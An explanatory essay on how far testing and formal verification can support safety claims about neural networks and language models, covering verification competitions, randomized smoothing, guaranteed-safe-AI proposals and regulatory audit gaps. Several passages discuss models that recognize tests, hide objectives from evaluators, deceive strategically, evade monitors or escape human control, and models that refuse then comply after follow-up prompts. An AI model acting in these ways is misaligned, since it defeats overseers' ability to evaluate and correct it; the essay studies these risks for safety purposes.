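The organizers of some tasks removed the easy problems, so these numbers are not success rates for typical problems. The only claims in the table that cover a complete domain are about tiny networks. VGGNet16 has far more parameters, but the 18 proofs about it cover only 18 sets of slightly altered images, in some of which only a single pixel can change.

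The controller certificates, which are among the richest properties in the competition, concern networks that steer a machine. For every state within the limits, the verifier has to show that the states the certificate marks as safe satisfy the safety constraints, and that the controller never leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. The second condition covers a sequence of actions because it applies again at every step. To make this proof possible, the designers combine the controller, the certificate and a description of the machine's movements into one network, so the proof's reliability for the real machine depends on how accurate that description is.

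Local proofs at many randomly drawn images support a claim about how often a network is robust, as in robust PAC learning. One network in the competition was trained on CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs, with a method that makes its robustness easier to prove. It labeled 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% of the test images keep their correct label when every color value changes by up to two brightness levels out of 255. It could neither prove nor disprove this for another 6.6% within 1,000 seconds.

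### Randomized smoothing

Random tests can also produce a certificate that covers every input in a neighborhood, if the developer changes the classifier. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analyzed this method, called *randomized smoothing*, in 2019. The *smoothed* classifier makes many copies of an image x, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the original network gives most often. The noise in each color value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

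Suppose the network gives a noisy copy of x the label "stop sign" with probability at least p, where p is above one half. If an attacker moves x by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves too, but the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of "stop sign" is then still at least

Φ(Φ^(−1)(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ^(−1) is its inverse. This stays above one half as long as r is less than

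R = σ × Φ^(−1)(p).

The smoothed classifier therefore gives the same label to every image within a distance R of x, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it by sampling. If 10,000 noisy copies of x all get the label "stop sign", the rule of three gives p ≥ 0.9997 at 95% confidence. Since Φ^(−1)(0.9997) is about 3.43, a σ of 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.86. The certificate covers infinitely many images, but it depends on random samples, and the method has up to a 5% chance of overstating p. More samples can reduce this chance as far as the developer likes, but not to zero.

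This result is consistent with the rule that black-box tests cannot exclude a rare failure. The original network could still fail on one image inside the radius, and the 10,000 tests would most likely miss it. But the smoothed classifier averages over a cloud of images, so a single image has almost no weight. By design, this averaging limits how fast the probabilities can change, whatever the network inside does, so the limit doesn't have to be established by testing.

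Randomized smoothing only needs to run the network, so it works for networks that are too large for exact verification. Cohen and colleagues reported an ImageNet classifier that was certifiably correct within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of test images. If color values are scaled from 0 to 1, that distance allows an attacker to change one value by half of its range, or all 150,528 values by about a third of a brightness level each. The added noise lowers ordinary accuracy, and every answer requires many runs of the network. The classifier estimates the most common label from a limited sample of runs, so it can occasionally return a wrong label or decline to answer.

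### Verification of language models

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify than simple ReLU networks because they multiply internal values together and use more complicated functions. VNN-COMP 2026 included two transformers that classify small photographs. The designers deliberately kept them small, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and replaced one standard component with another that is easier to analyze.

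*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a much larger model, GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. It tries to certify that the model's prediction of the next token stays the same throughout a small neighborhood of an input's internal representation. The method multiplies its calculated limits by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of 50 samples at one neighborhood size, but some of the results in the experiments turned out to be wrong. With a factor of 2, the share fell to 40%, and random tests and searches found no errors in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. These checks are finite in number, so they do not prove that the safety factor is always large enough. The neighborhoods are also so small that they probably contain no other real prompt.

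Another approach is to verify a small network that takes a large network's output as its input. In one VNN-COMP 2026 task, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 ReLUs classifies them, for example to recognize when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The designers generated variations of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained the resulting points. The verifier had to determine whether the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The best tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and refuting 662. A proof doesn't show that a new rewording of the sentence will fall inside the box, because that depends on the language model, which nobody verified.

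The field is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* had 8 teams and 16 regular benchmarks, and the 2026 competition had 11 teams and 24. That year, the verification tool α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems. But none of the regular problems involved a general-purpose language model or a property such as "never helps anyone build a weapon", and researchers disagree about whether it will ever be possible to verify advanced AI.

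Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect, including one by the winner. Some of these were invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect answers, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. The organizers eventually want to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Users would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the tool.

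### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

General verifiers treat a network as a large set of equations. Someone who understands how the network works might be able to write a shorter proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues tried this on one-layer transformers that find the largest of K numbers. They used *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behavior.

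*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers turn their explanation of a network into a program that calculates a lower limit on the network's accuracy from its weights. The limit must hold in the worst case, so a poor explanation should weaken the limit without making it false. For example, if the network chooses the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, running all 64^4 (about 17 million) possible inputs gives its exact accuracy. A proof that uses the explanation can cover many inputs in one calculation, but the limit it gives is usually lower than the exact accuracy.

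Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that better understanding leads to shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations give tighter limits. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that their explanation did not cover. Suppose a network has 100 unexplained terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01. In practice they may nearly cancel, but a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which could produce a total error of 1. In a large model, such errors could overwhelm everything the explanation gets right. The paper suggests replacing worst-case limits with estimates of typical behavior, which would give up the guarantee.

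These proofs also concern accuracy, so they establish only a rate unless they guarantee 100%. *Evaluating Explanations* lists two later applications of the method, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. The original experiments left out standard components of language models and produced no qualitatively new insights into the networks.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. People sometimes argue that proofs covering every input in a region are impossible, and they usually cite this theorem.

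The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever print the word "launch". Given any program P that does not print anything, we could write a new program that runs P and then prints "launch". The new program prints the word exactly when P stops, so the checker could determine whether P stops, which Turing showed is impossible in general.

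Rice's theorem does not apply to a single pass through a network of fixed size, because such a pass always finishes after a fixed number of steps. If the inputs are digital and of limited length, there are finitely many of them, so trying them all always gives the right answer. For ReLU networks with continuous inputs, case splitting also always gives the right answer. Either calculation might take longer than the age of the universe, but that is a problem of running time, which NP-completeness describes better than Rice's theorem does.

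Undecidability returns when a system has unlimited time and memory. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a network that feeds its outputs back into itself can simulate any computer program if it calculates with unlimited precision. A language model that can write and run programs, and store as much as it likes, can also simulate any program. So no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it will ever delete a certain file. The question becomes decidable if we limit it to the first million steps and limit the length of the model's outputs and outside inputs.

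Even for unlimited systems, the theorem rules out only a method that works for all of them, so a proof about a particular system may still be possible. For example, if every output of a program passes through a filter that removes the word "launch", we can examine the filter to prove that the program never outputs that word, however complicated the rest of the program is.

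## What can be claimed in place of "safe on all inputs"

The developer of a general-purpose language model can neither test every prompt nor, with current tools, prove that none causes a failure. They can still make a weaker claim that the evidence supports, or build the system so that it stays safe even if the network fails on some inputs.

### Five claims and the evidence they need

The table lists five claims, roughly from the easiest to establish to the hardest.

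| Claim | Evidence needed | Correctly worded example |
|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | One failing input that other people can run again | "In reply to this prompt, the model wrote a working phishing email." |
| The failure rate is low on the test distribution | Independent random draws from a stated distribution, made after the last change to the model, and a reliable judge | "We drew 10,000 prompts at random from March's queries, and reviewers found no harmful reply. At 95% confidence, at most 3 in 10,000 replies to such prompts are harmful." |
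| The failure rate is low under a bounded shift | The same, plus a good reason to accept the limit on the shift | "If no query becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in March, the limit rises to 3 in 1,000." |
| The network is safe throughout a region | A proof from the weights, or a test of every input in the region | "If the other aircraft is directly ahead, within these limits of distance and speed, the network never advises 'clear of conflict'." |
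| The network is safe on all inputs | The same, for the whole input set X | "With its table of corrections, this HCAS network gives the right advice at all 53,792 grid points." |

The examples are longer than "the model is safe" because their truth depends on the details. Even careful writers can overstate a rate claim. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that rate would complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time. At 95% confidence, the test supports an upper limit of three failures per million miles. For harms rarer than Kaur's boundary (about 1.4 divided by the number of trials), a clean result hardly changes the odds.

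A claim about a region of inputs is harder to establish than an error rate, but not always more useful. Each proof about the image network VGGNet16 covers only slightly altered versions of one photograph. A user would learn much more about ordinary use from tests on a random sample of 10,000 photographs.

If attackers search for a failure and find none, the developer can report how hard the attackers tried, for example: "Twenty people spent 40 hours each looking for a prompt that makes the model explain how to build a bomb, and none succeeded." This is evidence about what attackers with similar skills and tools can do, but it does not establish a failure rate.

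### The case for requiring proof

Some researchers think that rate claims are not enough for AI systems more intelligent than people. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control over such systems. They distinguish a world that happens to be safe from one that people have very good reason to believe is safe. They expect a hostile superhuman AI to find and exploit the weak points of any system without a proof of safety. This extends the earlier argument about selected inputs to a far more capable attacker. But no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and a simple program on cheap hardware can check a proof, whoever wrote it.

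Tegmark and Omohundro propose using neural networks to help discover useful algorithms, which AI tools would then turn into ordinary programs that carry proofs of their own safety. They propose this instead of verifying today's language models, whose inner workings they consider too messy. Secure hardware would block any program or action that lacked a safety proof, such as launching a drone or starting a machine that makes DNA.

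In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gives a small example. A network had learned to add numbers, an automated tool wrote Python code for the algorithm it had learned, and a proof then showed that the code adds any numbers correctly. The proof covers only the code. Extending it to the network would also require a proof that the network and the code agree on every input, but this is unnecessary if only the code is used.

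Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a broader program called *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model.

They accept that tests find real problems, but point out that testers can miss serious ones. OpenAI and outside experts evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. In their view, every purely empirical evaluation relies on strong assumptions, above all that deployment inputs resemble test inputs. These assumptions are doubtful if a system can recognize tests, or if it changes the world enough to create new situations.

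"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes a guarantee that need not be a universal claim. It ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the state space it has not covered. Level 9 requires an upper bound on the probability of failure that is certain to be correct given the world model. A proof that this probability is zero is a special case of such a bound.

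Their main historical example also concerns a rate. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the figure to less than 0.4% per decade. Likewise, Tegmark says in his talk that artificial general intelligence without at least "quantitative safety bounds" should be illegal, and compares this to the rules for medicines. Regulators approve medicines based on trials that measure how often patients are harmed, which do not show that a medicine never harms anyone. So these proponents mainly reject bounds that rest on tests alone.

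### Proofs about a model of the world

Mathematicians and engineers usually object to such proposals on the grounds that a proof applies only to the objects it defines. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) illustrates this with the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that its onboard software would not fail because of internal bugs. The result did not rule out a faulty transistor or guarantee a safe landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

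Dickson thinks the gap is much wider for the threats that most worry AI researchers. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require an accurate model of the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. He concludes that proofs will at best cover rough approximations of how AI systems behave in the physical world over short periods.

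One commenter replied that Dickson had criticized the most extreme version of the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues give narrower examples, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make listed pathogens. In the discussion, Omohundro agreed that nobody can currently determine which DNA sequences are harmful, but he similarly suggested that a synthesizer could accept only sequences approved and digitally signed by an authority. The proof would cover the signature check and the hardware, and human experts would still judge the biology. He also conceded that proofs cannot prevent physical breakdowns, and said the aim is to bound their probability and limit the damage.

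This answers the objection for the synthesizer, but only by making a weaker claim. "This machine makes only approved sequences" would remain true if the authority approved a dangerous sequence by mistake. An attacker who cannot defeat the machine can still try to deceive the authority into approving one.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to the charge that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the AI stays safe for n steps if the model is right. The AI will then stay safe in the real world with probability at least

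(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is one in a million, this is 99% for 10,000 steps but only 37% for a million. The result is a claim about a rate, and someone has to justify ε. If the only evidence is a record of correct predictions, the rule of three requires about three million of them, drawn from the conditions the AI will meet. The problem of finite testing has then moved from the network to the world model. That can still be progress, because physicists have better reasons to trust a model of a falling object than anyone has to trust an unexplained network. Moving the problem helps much less when the world model has to predict how people react to advice.

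They also argue that an AI that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must have an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This is only partly convincing, because a plan can succeed if the planner understands the few things the plan depends on, whereas a safety proof has to allow for every way harm could occur. Finally, they reply that every safety argument makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

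Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used software-testing library, is not persuaded. Speaking only for himself in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because one still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather ask directly which threats are worrying and why they might or might not happen. He supports formal verification as one method among several, and objects mainly to exaggerated claims for it.

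Writing the specification can be as hard as building the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues ask how anyone would formalize the rule that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, when harm depends on many facts about the user and is sometimes disputed. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behavior faces fundamental limits. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the AI should do. But a tester can work without a complete specification, because people can judge each reply without first writing a rule for all possible replies.

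### Low risk and monitoring

Defenders of empirical methods point out that no safety-critical field has universal guarantees. Airliners crash and medicines have side effects. Dickson writes that no engineered system comes with a proof of its physical safety. On this view, a developer should show that the risk is low, watch for failures after release and correct them quickly.

Monitoring can limit the damage from failures even when the failure rate is unknown. Suppose monitors notice half of all failures, each independently of the others. On average, the first failure they notice is the second one to occur, whether failures happen once in a thousand uses or once in a billion. If the developer shuts the system down at once, the expected damage is about two failures. A slower response adds the failures that happen in the meantime. This works well for harms that society can absorb, such as a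 wrong answer about tax law, but not if a single failure is a catastrophe or the system can hide its failures from the monitors.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, discuss a version of this view, in which good tests and a structured safety argument give regulators probability bounds to act on, as in aviation and medical devices. They accept it for specific properties with moderate possible harm, such as demographic bias or robustness to listed changes in the input, but not for claims that a model has no hidden objectives, does not deceive strategically or shows no early signs of escaping human control. In their view, the rules for aviation and medical devices work partly because engineers know fairly well how these products fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which they operate. Frontier AI systems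 do not yet have comparable limits.

That is a fair distinction, although aviation gained its knowledge partly through accidents. It also suggests that we could strengthen the empirical case by limiting where an AI system operates and what it can do until we better understand its failures.

### What laws ask for and what evaluators can show

Seth and Sankarapu are mainly concerned that laws and official guidelines rely on more than behavioral tests can show. They reviewed 21 instruments, including binding laws, voluntary codes and the safety frameworks of AI companies. For each, they compared the model access that its accepted evidence seems to require with the access that independent evaluators normally get. They call the difference the *audit gap*.

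In their table, 16 instruments get an amber rating, meaning that outsiders with better access could check part of what is claimed. Three, including California's SB-53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, get a red rating because the necessary access is not widely used. Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, is the only one with a partly green rating, since much of it concerns properties that tests can measure. A United Nations resolution gets no rating.

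The hardest properties to check are absences, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during tests can produce the same test results as a model that has none. This is the earlier argument about the functions f and g, except that here the model has a motive to make the results match.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their ratings are partly normative and that they checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts. For example, they summarize SB-53 as requiring developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. They infer that the published report is meaningful only if the developer can establish, among other things, that the model shows no early signs of escaping human control, but they acknowledge that a company can comply with the law without establishing this. Their review is therefore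 better evidence that outsiders cannot verify broad safety claims than that the law requires companies to make such claims.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which gets an amber rating, applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. A provider can do all of this without claiming that no input causes a failure, and the duty to report incidents presupposes that some failures will happen.

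Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. For example, simple classifiers called *probes* check a network's internal activity for signs of a property such as deception. They cite experiments in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive replies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. These rates also come from a test set, and a probe may miss a kind of deception that the set did not include. Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that internal evidence could be as fragile as behavioral evidence, because a probe can give reproducible results even if what it detects is not what makes the model behave safely. They would therefore require three kinds of internal evidence to agree, and have independent evaluators publish the result even if the check fails.

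Evaluators made similarly limited claims in autumn 2026. In late September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary document at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that neither the companies nor outside evaluators thought current methods could ensure that AI systems always behave as intended. It added that the EU's AI Act recommends but does not require outside evaluation.

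Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are very informative beyond the test settings. He also saw fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of goals beyond the task. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another nonprofit, called evaluations some of the industry's best evidence about safety. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned in an open statement that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them while the models believe nobody is watching.

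Some of the limits were practical, such as time. SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

In November, Business Standard reported on a paper in which Anthropic argued that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use. A model may refuse a request at first and comply after several follow-up questions. Anthropic recommends simulating whole conversations and failing the model if any reply is inappropriate. If each reply has an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 20 replies has about a 2% chance of including a harmful one. A claim about a failure rate should therefore specify whether the rate is per reply or per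 conversation.

### Accepting only tested inputs

A developer can avoid the universal claim about a network by changing the system around it, for example by making the input set X small enough to test completely. Suppose a museum guide offers visitors 20 buttons on each of five successive screens. There are 20^5 = 3.2 million possible sequences, and a computer could run the network on all of them. If the network always gives the same reply to the same sequence, and people or a trustworthy program can judge the replies, the museum can establish that no sequence produces an unacceptable reply. With ten screens there would be about ten trillion sequences, and judging all the replies would be far harder.

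The rounding layer that Jia and Rinard added to collision-avoidance networks does the same job without rejecting any input, because it replaces each input with a tested one. The signed DNA sequences in Omohundro's proposal are a third example, though they rely on an authority's approval instead of a test.

The part of the system that rejects untested inputs has to be exact. A program that compares an input with a list of tested inputs is easy to get right. If a second neural network decides whether an input is similar enough to the tested ones, the developer needs a universal claim about that network instead. Exact restrictions also limit what the system is useful for. Visitors can't type their own questions into the museum guide, and its operator could store the approved replies and do without the network.

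### Checking each output

Another way is to allow any input and check every answer before anyone relies on it. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) defines such a checker precisely. The checker takes a program and an input. It very probably approves the program's answer if the program is correct on every input, and whatever the input is, it very probably rejects a wrong answer.

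Dijkstra's multiplication circuit shows how much work this can save. Trying all 2^54 products was hopeless, but a simple method can check each product as the circuit produces it. Suppose the circuit outputs c for a × b.

1. Pick one of the first 1,000 prime numbers at random and call it p.
2. Divide a, b and c by p and keep only the remainders.
3. Multiply the remainders of a and b, divide the result by p, and compare the remainder with that of c.

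The remainders always match if c is right, and otherwise match only when p divides the error, c − ab. The error is smaller than 2^54, and the 15 smallest primes multiplied together exceed 2^54, so the error has at most 14 different prime factors. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 14 in 1,000, and it passes three independent checks with probability below 3 in a million. The check itself must work, but it only multiplies numbers below 7,919, and a computer running a million tests a second can try all of the roughly 63 million pairs in about a minute.

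Unlike a failure rate, the 3 in a million comes from the random choice of primes and holds for every a and b, including a pair that an attacker selected because the circuit gets it wrong. Researchers call this property *soundness*. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives the general definition for an *interactive proof*, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. The proof is sound if, for every false statement and every possible prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most δ. An attacker can retry the same false statement but will need about 1/δ attempts on average, and the developer can make δ tiny by adding checks.

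Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum applied this idea to neural networks in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). Their *Self-Proving models* give an answer and then try to prove to a fixed verifier that it is correct. One of their tasks was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

Suppose a network outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, with the numbers −1 and 3 as proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides the left side of this equation, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger. An answer of 12 would fail the first check because 12 does not divide 30. An answer of 3 would pass that check, but no integers x and y could complete the proof, because 84x + 30y is always a multiple of 6.

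The reasoning is the same for every pair of positive whole numbers, so it establishes the universal claim that the system never releases a wrong answer. This requires no knowledge of the network. Even if a hidden unit corrupts the network's answer to one particular pair, the verifier will reject that answer. The network's failure rate still determines how often the system gives no answer, which ordinary tests can estimate well.

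Tegmark and Omohundro rely on the same principle when they suggest that even an inscrutable AI could supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. A trusted program would check the proof, so people would not need to trust the AI.

The method only works for properties that a program can check. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that the verifiers for Self-Proving models are written by hand, and nobody knows how to write one for "this advice is harmless". A person could review each reply instead, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people make mistakes, while the classical theory assumes the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. Repeating the check may not help much, because an argument that misleads one reviewer may also mislead the next. If a neural network acts as the reviewer, it has its own failure set.

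Rejecting an answer must also be safe. A calculator can show an error message, but a car on a motorway must still be controlled. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should monitor whether the assumptions behind its safety proof still hold, and switch to a backup system if they do not. The backup would follow fewer safety rules, which depend on weaker assumptions. Such a car needs a guarantee for the monitor and the backup, but not for every network used in normal driving.

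### From "no guarantee" to "unacceptable"

The lack of a universal guarantee does not by itself determine whether people should use a system. Concluding that the system is unacceptable also requires premises about how bad a failure would be, how often the system will have a chance to fail, and what would happen without it.

Suppose a test that found no failures puts an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on a model's failure rate. If the model recommends films, even a much higher rate would be tolerable. If it helps hospital staff with 1,000 difficult cases a year, the limit allows for an average of 0.3 failures a year, and whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the failures are and whether a doctor would notice them. If anyone on the internet can use the model, attackers will look for inputs that make it fail, and the limit no longer applies.

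Whether to use a network without a universal guarantee also depends on the alternatives. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 close encounters between aircraft ends in a collision without a collision-avoidance network, and at most 1 in 100,000 does with it. Rejecting the network because it lacks a universal guarantee would mean accepting at least ten times as many collisions. The pilots have no universal guarantee either. The comparison would be different if a simpler program that was proved safe on all inputs could do the same job.

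The argument for requiring proof is strongest when a single failure would be irreversible, capable adversaries are looking for one, and waiting would do little harm. Tegmark and Omohundro believe that these conditions hold for superhuman AI and that proofs will soon be feasible. A critic can accept everything they say about the limits of testing and still doubt that proofs will soon be feasible. If nobody can produce the proofs, requiring them amounts to a ban on such systems. A ban may be the right policy if the danger is great enough, but justifying it requires estimates of the danger and of what people would give up, and theorems about testing cannot provide those estimates.
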